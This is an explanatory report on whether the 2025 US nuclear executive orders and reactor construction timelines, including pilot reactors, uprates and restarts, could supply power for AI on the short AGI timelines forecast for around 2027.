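# New nuclear power and short AGI timelines in US energy policy

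## What did the 2025 nuclear orders promise, and what does "AGI by 2027" mean?

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders to restart the construction of nuclear reactors in the United States. Their longest-term target is to quadruple the size of the country's nuclear fleet by 2050, and all four mention artificial intelligence (AI) or the data centers that house it. Around the same time, some AI developers and forecasters were naming 2027 as the year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Most of the reactors in the orders would deliver no electricity until the 2030s, so building them to power AI seems hard to reconcile with expecting AGI by 2027. Whether the two ideas actually conflict depends on exactly what the orders promised and how firmly anyone meant the 2027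 date.

### Why AI needs electricity

AI models run on specialised chips in data centers and use electricity at two stages. During training, many thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data, often for months. After training, chips use more electricity each time the model answers a user.

The electricity loads from training AI models and from running them have both grown. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, collects estimates of this growth. The computation used to train the leading models had grown about threefold a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more on chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took between 3,000 and 10,000 times as much as its GPT-2 of 2019. Electricity use also rises, but more slowly than computation because chips improve.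 Running a model takes more computation the longer it works on a problem. Aschenbrenner estimated that the models of 2024 could usefully work for the equivalent of a few human minutes, and that stretching this to several months would mean generating about ten thousand times as much text per task. The load from running a model continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

Engineers measure this demand in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power. A large conventional reactor gives about 1 GW, and the whole US nuclear fleet about 100 GW. Smaller designs, which their makers hope to build partly in factories, include small modular reactors (SMRs) of up to roughly 300 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) and microreactors of up to roughly 20 MW. Owners can also get more power from existing plants through an uprate, which raises the output of a running reactor, or a restart, which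 brings a closed plant back into service. Data-center companies care most about speed-to-power, how soon a site can get the electricity it needs. For a reactor, the limit is lead time, the time from the decision to build to the first regular delivery of electricity.

### The four orders

The earliest of the headline deadlines was July 4, 2026. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), required the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors for a pilot program outside the national laboratories, with the goal that each reach criticality by that date. Criticality is the point at which a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor can reach it at almost zero power, without producing useful heat or electricity. Jane Nakano and Leslie Abrahams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think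 tank, found the deadline so short that they suspected the drafters were using the word in a looser sense (*White House Executive Orders Target Ambitious Nuclear Deployment*).

Civilian power reactors normally need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. Trump's order puts the pilots under the Department of Energy instead, on the ground that they are for research and do not produce commercial electricity. A pilot that met the deadline could show that a design works, but its owner would need some other authorization before selling power to a data center.

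Executive Order 14299, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), comes closest to promising a reactor for AI by 2027. It directs the Secretary of Energy to open federal sites to privately financed reactors that would power AI infrastructure, among other uses, with a goal of having one operating at the first site within 30 months, by November 23, 2027. The order also requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. Neither provision sets a minimum size, so a single microreactor would satisfy either.

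That order also requires the Energy Secretary to begin designating AI data centers at or linked to the department's sites as critical defense facilities, "where appropriate". The equipment that powers them, including non-nuclear generation such as gas plants, then counts as critical to defense too. The department must set aside at least 20 metric tons of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) for private projects that it authorizes on its sites to power AI and other infrastructure. HALEU is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, above the level that today's plants burn, and many newer reactor designs need it.

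Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), covers licensing. Trump blamed the NRC for much of the long lull in reactor building and gave it 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. The new rules must require a decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within one year on keeping an old one running. These deadlines may be paused only for the applicant's own failures. They shorten the stage before construction but not construction itself. The order also contains the most quoted figure in the four orders, an expansion of nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050.

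Executive Order 14302, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), deals with full-size plants. It directs the Department of Energy to prioritize work with industry on 5 GW of uprates and on having ten new large reactors with complete designs under construction by 2030. It is unclear whether the 2030 date also applies to the uprates, but CSIS reads it that way. The department's loan office is to favor nuclear projects, including restarts of closed plants. The most likely candidate for the ten new reactors is the AP1000, made by the American company Westinghouse. In *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power*, Alexander Kaufman, a journalist who covers nuclear power, names two other large designs that could qualify, one from GE Hitachi and one from South Korea.

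| Promise | Deadline | What meeting it yields | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pilot reactors reach criticality | July 4, 2026 (a goal) | A test, with no commercial electricity | 14301 |
| NRC finishes new rules, with an 18-month cap on licensing decisions | November 23, 2026 | Faster permission to build | 14300 |
| A reactor operates at the first Energy Department site | November 23, 2027 (a goal) | Possibly electricity, amount unstated | 14299 |
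| An Army reactor operates at a domestic base | September 30, 2028 | Possibly electricity, amount unstated | 14299 |
| 5 GW of uprates | 2030, on one reading | Electricity from existing plants | 14302 |
| Ten large reactors under construction | 2030 | Building sites | 14302 |
| 400 GW of nuclear capacity | 2050 | Electricity, about 300 GW more than in 2024 | 14300 |

An executive order can direct federal agencies only within existing law, and it cannot spend money that Congress has not granted. All four orders make their provisions subject to appropriations. Nakano and Abrahams pointed out that, shortly before the signing, the House of Representatives had passed a bill cutting unused subsidy money from the loan office that Order 14302 relies on. Some of the orders' content was also not new. Brett Rampal, a nuclear analyst at the consultancy Veriten, told Kaufman that uprates and talks about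 new large reactors were already under way. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, told him that most of the NRC reforms repeated what a 2024 law already required. The orders mainly added dates and presidential pressure.

### What quadrupling would take

Going from 100 GW to 400 GW between 2025 and 2050 means adding 300 GW in 25 years, an average of 12 GW a year. An AP1000 produces about 1.1 GW, so the country would need to finish about eleven of them every year from 2025. It would need 40 a year if it built 300 MW SMRs instead, or 600 a year if it built 20 MW microreactors.

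By May 2025, Kaufman noted, the United States had completed three reactors this century. During the first nuclear boom, between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later finished, according to Order 14300. That is between five and six a year, and many were smaller than an AP1000. Trump's target would require roughly double that rate for 25 years.

Spreading the new capacity evenly across the years to 2050 is also the most favorable assumption. No company was building a large reactor in the United States when Trump signed the orders, and a unit that starts construction near 2030 will not deliver power until well into the 2030s. If deliveries begin only in 2035, adding 300 GW by 2050 takes 20 GW a year, or about eighteen AP1000s. The nearer targets of ten large reactors and 5 GW of uprates would add about 16 GW, one twentieth of the total. Restarts add little,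 since Nakano and Abrahams judge that only a handful of the two dozen plants closed in the past 50 years could reopen. Any reactor that retires before 2050 adds to the new capacity needed.

A target like this sets a direction more than a construction schedule, and it had a bipartisan precedent in the Biden administration's November 2024 goal of adding 200 GW by 2050. For AGI by 2027, the table matters more than the headline target. The orders promise no electricity from new reactors before the Army's 2028 deadline, except whatever a single reactor of unstated size might supply from late 2027, and none at the scale of a large plant until after 2030.

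### What forecasters mean by AGI, and by a year

People use "AGI" to mean several related things. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and propose to measure these with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Aschenbrenner meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) tabulates such definitions and criticizes each, partly on the grounds that human thinking is itself not very general.

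The disagreement matters because AI that can do AI research may come well before AI that has taken over most office work, and the two would need very different amounts of electricity. A vague threshold can still be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say exactly when they entered it, but from the valley they can see it clearly and plan their climb around it.

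An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that threshold. A short timeline puts most of the probability within the next few years.

Aschenbrenner's essay, which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", did much to popularize the phrase. He estimated that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, better chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms together multiplied the effective computation behind a model by between 30,000 and a million. Other improvements, such as step-by-step reasoning, let models use what they had already learned. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He argued that if the trends held, effective computation would grow by another factor of about 100,000 in the four years to the end of 2027, and models' abilities would make another jump of the same size, to the level of an expert.

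He also wrote that the error bars were large. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and progress could stall if they found no way around that. Spending could not keep multiplying indefinitely, so if the current surge fell short of AGI, he expected much slower progress after the early 2030s. Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published on the legal and security site Lawfare, argued that the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny than the essay gave them.

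The other source of the date is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025, the month before Trump signed the orders. In it, AI agents become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and systems far beyond human ability follow by early 2028. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also left OpenAI. When the group began drafting in January 2024, his median estimate for AGI was 2027, meaning that he thought it as likely to arrive before that point as after it. By publication his median had moved to 2028. The group kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the single most likely year, and partly because, as his co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.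 Another co-author, Eli Lifland, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as at least close to the most likely year. His own median for AGI at publication was 2031.

The mode and median are far apart because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take decades, so the probability climbs quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, shows how slow that fall is. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone short of AGI at which an AI does any programming task at a leading AI company much faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of three professional forecasters was 2033. Each of them gave a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the true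 date. These ranges began in 2026 or 2027 and ended in 2040 or later.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had reported a confident prediction of 2027 that nobody on the team had made. Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show how much uncertainty a single year conceals. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to past 2050. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

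Some people were more confident in short timelines. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whom Ord quotes, said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In February he called it almost certain by 2030. His forecast puts almost no probability on the years when the new large reactors would start up, whereas Kokotajlo's, as of early 2026, put about half its probability there.

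## How long does it take to get power from a new reactor in the United States?

*Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the time from initial planning to operation at 10 to 15 years for a traditional large nuclear plant. Almost all US experience with building large reactors this century comes from one project, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which took longer than 15 years. Developers of small modular reactors (SMRs) promise to be quicker, but no American SMR has yet run commercially.

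A plant needs a site, a finished design, a license, money and customers, construction, fuel and a grid connection. Some of this work can overlap, but the longest parts mostly have to be done one after another.

### From site to grid

A developer needs land with cooling water, stable ground and a way to reach the transmission grid. For large reactors, existing nuclear sites already meet many of these needs. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*, from September 2024, cites an Energy Department finding that 54 operating and retired nuclear plants have room for at least one AP1000, or about 60 GW in all. That is a fifth of what Trump's 2050 target would add. Communities that already host a reactor are also far more likely to support another. Developers can start on siting before the other steps. Elementl, which has an agreement to supply Google, is preparing three sites and will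 pick the reactor later.

The design has to be settled before the builder can order most parts, and changes become expensive once crews are on site. Vogtle's builders went through almost 200 license amendments, according to Heatmap's *Trump's Nuclear Dream Only Works in a Few Places*. An AP1000 ordered now could start from the Vogtle design as built, which is a good argument for ordering more of them. A new small modular reactor design has no finished plant to copy. Regulatory approval also doesn't guarantee that a design will be built. By May 2025 the NRC had approved two NuScale designs, and Heatmap found no plans to deploy either.

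A company can license a new reactor in two ways. A combined license covers building and operating a particular reactor at a particular site, and getting one can take almost a decade. Kairos Power and TerraPower, a reactor company that Bill Gates co-founded, chose instead to get a construction permit from the NRC first and a separate operating license later. This lets a company start building while it finishes the details, but it must pass a second review before the plant can run. Either way, a company can excavate and put up ordinary buildings without the NRC's permission, but it needs that permission to build the parts that matter for nuclear safety. TerraPower held its ground-breaking ceremony in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in June 2024 and announced the official start of construction in April 2026.

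Even a company that already holds a license faces a long wait. Duke Energy has one for two AP1000s at its W.S. Lee site in South Carolina, which it considers the best place in the Carolinas for large reactors. In April 2025 it told state regulators that power would come about 13 to 14 years after a definite decision to build. A month later, after Trump had signed the orders, its spokesperson gave Heatmap no specific sign that the estimate had changed. Stein, the Breakthrough Institute analyst, told Heatmap that the old licenses describe roughly the design Vogtle started with. An owner would probably want to include many of the changes Vogtle made later, which would mean amending the license, and that takes time. Any such project would also have to assemble its suppliers and workforce from scratch.

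Lenders and customers can sign on while the NRC is still reviewing, but they must commit before main construction begins, and many projects stop at that point. CSIS argued that the obstacle was the risk of a cost overrun rather than the price of power. The Energy Department thought a new reactor could deliver power for about $100 per megawatt-hour, close to what Microsoft was reportedly paying for the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island. But an overrun on a project this size can bankrupt the developer. Neither utilities nor technology companies wanted to bear that risk, and state regulators did not want to pass it on to households. Similarly, Pendleton and Schuessler found in June 2026 that technology companies preferred to be customers and that their interest had not produced the financial backing for an order book. The federal government has begun to cover some of the early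 spending. In June 2026, it announced financing for parts with long manufacturing times for ten large reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026). Ordering these parts early is one of the few ways to overlap manufacturing with licensing.

Factories can make the fuel while crews build the plant, if the uranium is available. AP1000s use the same kind of fuel as today's reactors, but TerraPower's design needs HALEU. In December 2022, TerraPower delayed its planned 2028 opening by at least two years because the only commercial supplier of HALEU was Russian. Oklo, another developer, plans to use material recovered from the spent fuel of existing plants, which the United States does not yet reprocess at commercial scale. Once the reactor is complete, operators load the fuel, heat the cooling system, bring the reactor to criticality,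 connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages.

Connecting a reactor to the grid can take longer than getting the plant ready to run. Constellation Energy is reopening the Three Mile Island reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states, agreed to reconnect it from 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to carry all its power might not be complete until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). To avoid the delay, Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to let it transfer 760 MW of grid rights from an old fossil-fuel plant at Eddystone, also in Pennsylvania. FERC agreed on June 1, 2026. The developer of a new reactor on a new site may have no such rights to transfer.

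Placing the data center beside the reactor does not always avoid the problem. In November 2024, FERC rejected Amazon's proposal to draw power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, saying the agreement did not protect other customers from unfair costs.

### The record: Vogtle, the world and China

Southern Company's nuclear subsidiary applied for Vogtle's combined licenses in March 2008, and the NRC granted them in February 2012. Crews had been excavating since 2009 under an early permission, and they poured the first concrete for the reactors in 2013. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024. Unit 3 took 15 years and 4 months from application to commercial operation, and unit 4 took 16 years and 1 month.

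The owners had planned to open the pair in 2016 and 2017 at a cost of about $14 billion. CSIS puts the overrun at $17 billion, which more than doubled the price. The only other reactor that a US company finished this century, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, entered operation in 2016 after decades of interrupted work, so it is a poor guide to how long a new project would take.

Vogtle's licensing took about four years and its construction about ten. If the NRC had granted the licenses on the day it received the application, and the work had then taken as long as it did, unit 3 would still have needed more than eleven years. But the NRC also affects projects after licensing, and CSIS blames NRC policy for making engineering and construction very costly.

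Ten years of construction is close to the recent international average. Green (2026) reports figures from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026, an annual survey of the world's reactors, in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. Nine countries connected 16 reactors to their grids between 2023 and 2025, an average of 10.9 years after construction started. Without one outlier that took more than 35 years, the average is 9.1. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the industry's own numbers are similar. The American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026) gives an average of nine years worldwide for 2012 to 2021, and six years in China.

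Construction times vary widely around these averages. Among reactors that came online in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months (just over five years) and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163 months (more than thirteen years), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association, which represents the industry, attributes China's speed to building standard designs in series. China began nine reactors in 2025 and had 37 under construction in mid-2026, so its crews and factories can move from one unit to the next. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94 percent of the reactors that started construction in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

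New American reactors can open by the early 2030s only if US builders come close to the Chinese pace. Vogtle offers some reason to think they can, since its builders trained a workforce, developed suppliers and completed the design. CSIS cites one study in which the next AP1000 could cost at least 25 percent less. However, the benefit is largest if the next project follows immediately, while the same people and suppliers are available. Unit 4 opened in April 2024, and more than two years later no successor had started.

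### What is under way now

The leading US projects are all smaller reactors of new designs, and most of them have technology companies as backers or customers.

| Project | Size | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 2, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Up to 50 MW | Operating in 2030 |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer, Wyoming | 345 MW | In service in 2031 |
| TerraPower units for Meta | Two of 345 MW, with rights to six more | First two as early as 2032, the rest by 2035 |
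| Oklo, Pike County, Ohio | 1.2 GW, in units of 75 MW | Full capacity by 2034 |
| X-energy, near Richland, Washington | Four units of 80 MW at first | Construction begins by 2030 |

If Hermes 2 and the Kemmerer plant both open on time, they will supply just under 400 MW by the end of 2031, about a third of the output of one AP1000. The date listed for X-energy is for the start of construction, so even a five-year build would put its first power in the mid-2030s.

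The Kemmerer plant is the most advanced of the larger projects, and its schedule is already under strain. In a 2020 federal grant application, TerraPower named the engineering company Bechtel as its construction partner. The two parted ways in September 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). Bechtel had held a contract only for an earlier phase and was to finish a facility for handling sodium, the reactor's coolant. TerraPower will invite new bids for the main contract. Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026) reported that TerraPower was keeping its 2031 date.

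TerraPower had not named a replacement for Bechtel by mid-October (Meadows 2026, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*). When Bechtel left, it was choosing among about seven proposals to house up to 1,600 construction workers. The 2031 date allows about five years from the official start of construction, which is less time than the average Chinese reactor of the 2010s took. TerraPower has never built this design and has no lead contractor. It could still meet the date, but a delay of a few years would not be surprising.

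Order 14302 calls for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. By mid-2026 there were none. The 2025 edition of the status report found no power reactor under construction anywhere in the Americas, according to the Australian energy news site RenewEconomy. Green reports that the next edition counted 14 countries building reactors on July 1, 2026, up from 11, with Canada, Hungary and Uzbekistan added. The United States was therefore not on the list, presumably because TerraPower had not yet poured concrete for the reactor building. The company's 345 MW plant would not count as large in any case.

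No company appears to have started building a large reactor in the United States in the five months since, and the last construction start was in 2013. To start ten by the end of 2030, companies would have had to begin one about every five and a half months from July 2026. China starts them several times faster than that.

### More power from existing plants

The quickest nuclear power comes from existing plants. An uprate increases the output a reactor is allowed to produce. The owner may measure the reactor's heat more precisely, so that it can run closer to its limit, or install bigger turbines and pumps to use more steam. The site, the grid connection and most of the equipment are already in place, but the NRC must still approve the higher output.

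*Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google agreed to buy the output of 890 MW of uprates from Constellation for 20 years. The uprates are spread over 11 reactors, so each adds a modest 80 MW or so. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion. If all of that money pays for the uprates, they will cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, roughly a third of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt.

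The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Commitment* (2026), a fact sheet of October 27, 2026, reports about 4.7 GW of additional capacity toward a goal of 5 GW by 2029. The program behind the figure, called UPRISE, covers restarts as well as uprates. The uprates on the department's list total about 1.8 GW, with nearly 1.1 GW at Constellation's plants, 433 MW at those of the power company Vistra and over 300 MW in a package named after Vogtle. The three restarts would add roughly 2.3 GW, for a total of about 4.1 GW, so the figure probably includes them. The department says its loans support most of the investments, and projects it does not finance may account for the remaining 0.6 GW. The figure is a tally of projects the department has identified, and many of the owners have yet to install anything.

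Palisades, in Michigan, is the closest of the three restarts to delivering power. Its previous owner closed the 805 MW reactor in May 2022. Holtec International bought the plant to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 and had to stop when one of the 204 fuel assemblies tilted out of position. Holtec had a machine built in two weeks to retrieve the assembly.

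On October 29 Energy Secretary Chris Wright toured the Palisades plant and said he hoped it would restart by the end of November. He predicted a restart by the end of the year, according to Arney (2026), in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. The plant did not restart in November. On November 30, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that the fuel was in and the reactor closed up. To meet Wright's prediction, Holtec had a month to finish its remaining work, test the control and safety systems, bring the coolant up to operating temperature and pressure, reach criticality and connect to the grid.

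Constellation announced the restart of the 835 MW Crane plant in September 2024 with a target of 2028, and later moved the date forward to 2027. The NRC has finished its environmental review, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported in September. FERC's decision on the transfer of the Eddystone rights made an earlier start possible, although FERC said only that the transfer could make the plant fully operational before the end of 2030.

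The third is Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa. CSIS mentioned it in 2024 as a possible restart. Its owner, NextEra Energy, announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have the plant running by early 2029.

These restarts take three to five years from decision to power, even though the reactors ran for decades and their sites, buildings and power lines were already in place. Palisades and Crane matter most for anyone who expects AGI in 2027, because they will deliver about 1.6 GW by the end of that year if both keep to their dates. CSIS cites some estimates that US data centers would need 50 GW or more of additional power by 2030, so meeting the department's entire 5 GW goal would cover about a tenth of that need.

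### Two reactors decided on in May 2025

Suppose that in May 2025, the month of the orders, one utility decided to build an AP1000 and another company decided to build an SMR. How soon either reactor delivered power would depend mainly on when construction could start and how long it took.

An optimistic schedule for an AP1000 assumes that the site already has a license. The utility spends two years amending the license, raising money and ordering parts, then builds the reactor in six years, the average in China. The reactor starts supplying power in mid-2033, consistent with CSIS's best case of the early 2030s for new reactors. A typical schedule allows four years for licensing, as at Vogtle, and nine for construction, roughly the worldwide average, so power arrives in mid-2038. Duke's estimate of 13 to 14 years gives 2038 or 2039, and a project that took as long as Vogtle would finish in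 2040 or 2041.

In the optimistic schedule for the SMR, the company prepares its application in a year and the NRC decides in 18 months, the limit in Order 14300. Construction then takes five years, as TerraPower plans for its own reactor. The typical schedule matches TerraPower's whole project, from the grant application in 2020 through the start of construction in 2026 to the planned opening in 2031.

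| | Large, optimistic | Large, typical | SMR, optimistic | SMR, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2027 | Around 2031 |
| Construction takes | 6 years | 9 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| First power | 2033 | 2038 | 2032 | 2036 |

All four schedules assume that the fuel and the grid connection are ready on time. The two for the SMR deserve less confidence, because their five-year construction time comes from a developer's plan. Green writes that only two SMRs are operating in the world, one in China and one in Russia, even on a loose definition. If the typical SMR took the worldwide average of nine years to build, it would first produce power in about 2040.

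Shorter licensing would help, but not enough to bring power in the 2020s. If the NRC decided on the typical AP1000 within 18 months instead of four years, power would arrive around the end of 2035. Building it in six years instead of nine would save slightly more time. With both changes, the plant would start up in late 2032.

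## How far have the reactor pilots and the licensing reform shortened the wait?

Trump's orders were meant to shorten this schedule through the pilot reactors and faster licensing at the NRC. By early December 2026 the pilots had beaten their deadline, but none appeared to have generated electricity yet. Most of the new licensing rules were late.

### Five reactors in nine weeks

In August 2025 Energy Secretary Wright conceded that the goal of three reactors reaching criticality by July 4, 2026 might be too ambitious, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* (2026). Four did so by that date, and a fifth followed a month later.

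| Reactor | Design | Site | Critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 (Antares) | Sodium heat pipes, HALEU fuel | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 |
| Ward 250 (Valar Atomics) | Helium-cooled, up to 5 MW | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | June 18 |
| Unity (Deployable Energy) | Helium-cooled, 1 MW | Idaho National Laboratory | June 30 |
| Critical Test Reactor (Aalo Atomics) | Sodium-cooled, full-size core of a 10 MW design | Idaho National Laboratory | July 4 |
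| Groves (Oklo) | Test reactor for making isotopes | Private land, Lockhart, Texas | August 5 |

Antares hopes to supply military bases. Its Mark-0 uses TRISO fuel, tiny uranium particles with several protective coatings each. John Wagner, director of the Idaho laboratory, told the Washington Examiner that the reactor had produced essentially no measurable energy, and added, "This is not electricity generation. It is not full-power operation." The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the test confirmed the reactor could operate safely, but a test at zero power cannot show that.

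Valar, a startup founded in 2023, built on a site in Utah that had been empty nine months earlier. Three Air Force cargo planes carried the reactor there from California in February. The design also uses TRISO fuel and is rated at only 100 kilowatts of heat for the first tests, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Valar aimed to run the reactor at power by July 4, a harder target than the order set. It announced criticality in June and said it had begun to raise the power.

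Deployable Energy took about 150 days from the start of its project to criticality. Its Unity reactor runs on standard low-enriched fuel, so it does not depend on scarce HALEU. The company has told the NRC that it holds letters of intent worth more than $10 billion, some from data centers, according to Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026). Such letters do not usually bind the customer to buy.

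Aalo's reactor went critical at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, eight months after the company broke ground. The Department calls it Aalo-X, but according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026), it is a full-scale, zero-power version of Aalo-X, and the company is building, at the same laboratory, the reactor that will make electricity.

Oklo had also aimed for July 4. Its Groves reactor is the least relevant of the five to data centers, since the future commercial version would produce isotopes for medicine, industry and research (Department of Energy, *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*, 2026). But Oklo built it on private land in less than a year, which no other pilot had done, according to Patel (2026) in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*.

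On July 1 the Department of Energy declared the July 4 goal met, counting Unity as the third reactor. The order had called for at least three reactors in a pilot program outside the national laboratories, and Unity was not in that program. Its developer, Deployable, had entered through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, a successor program that the Department set up in March 2026 for companies outside the original ten. Nuclear News concluded that the Department had met the spirit of the order but perhaps not its letter. Aalo, which was in the pilot program, resolved this problem three days later.

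The reactors' locations are harder to reconcile with the order's phrase "outside the National Laboratories." On July 4 only Ward 250 was outside a national laboratory, and Groves later became the second. The Department mostly responds by not mentioning location. Its July 1 announcement says the order directed it to authorize three advanced reactors and bring them to criticality, and it praises the Idaho laboratory for speeding up the work. A generous reader could take the phrase to mean reactors that private companies, rather than the laboratories, build and own.

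Location affects lead time, and Idaho is an unusually easy place to build a test reactor. Mark-0 was the 53rd reactor at the site since 1951, so the staff, the security and the experience with nuclear fuel were already there. Ward 250 and Groves are better evidence of how fast a company could work elsewhere, and they were also quick.

### What a zero-power test leaves open

CSIS's analysts had doubted that the order could mean criticality in the strict sense, but the companies met it in that sense, which is a narrow standard. In a zero-power test, the core stays cool and no fluid has to carry heat away (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). Operators learn whether the core goes critical when their calculations predict it will, and whether the control systems start and stop the reaction properly. Companies also learn how to buy the parts,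 handle the fuel and get through the Department's safety review. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the pro-nuclear group ClearPath, point out that physicists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942 with a pile of bricks.

The harder engineering begins when the core heats up. Valar makes a similar distinction, saying that criticality proves the physics and power operations prove the engineering. Hot fuel absorbs neutrons differently from cold fuel, so the reaction changes as the power rises. A reactor that has run at power also keeps giving off heat after shutdown, because its fission products keep decaying. The cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima melted because that heat was not removed. A zero-power reactor builds up almost no fission products, so running one does not show whether the cooling could remove that heat.

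Generating electricity requires additional equipment. Aalo has chosen a 10 MW steam turbine and generator from Baker Hughes, which will have to work with a sodium-cooled reactor that has never run hot. The plant must then keep running, because a data center needs power for years at a stretch, and parts that survive a week of testing can corrode or crack over months.

The tests give even less information about what the reactors will cost and whether companies can build them repeatedly. For example, BWXT made Mark-0's fuel with uranium it processed from scrap provided by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency (BWXT, 2026). Scrap can fill one test core, but a company that plans to sell dozens of reactors needs a regular supply. In October Antares signed a multiyear fuel agreement with BWXT. Kincer and Houghtalen consider the program a success but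 say the companies still have to show reliable operation, repeatable manufacturing and a competitive price.

The amounts of power are also small. If Ward 250, Unity and Aalo-X all ran at full design power, they would together supply 16 MW, about 1.5 percent of the output of one AP1000. Matching one AP1000 would take 110 of Aalo's 10 MW reactors. Aalo's plan is to use a million-square-foot factory, from which it hopes to sell reactors in 50 MW groups. If the factory works, it could cut construction time in a way that no licensing rule can, but no company has yet delivered a commercial unit.

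### Electricity in 2027, if the companies keep their dates

Antares and Aalo both plan to generate electricity in 2027. Antares intends to use a new reactor, the Mark-1, which was still going through the Department's safety review in late October (Patel 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). Aalo plans to run Aalo-X in Idaho beside a small AI data center, in partnership with Crusoe, which builds AI infrastructure (Patel 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*).

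Aalo's project is also the government's most likely way to meet its goal of having a reactor operating at an Energy Department site by November 23, 2027. A 10 MW reactor would be enough. Aalo has less than a year left. It built its zero-power reactor in eight months, but Aalo-X also needs a working cooling system, a turbine and a customer on site, and the company has to raise the power in steps before the reactor can run continuously. A start in late 2027 is possible, but 2028 seems more likely.

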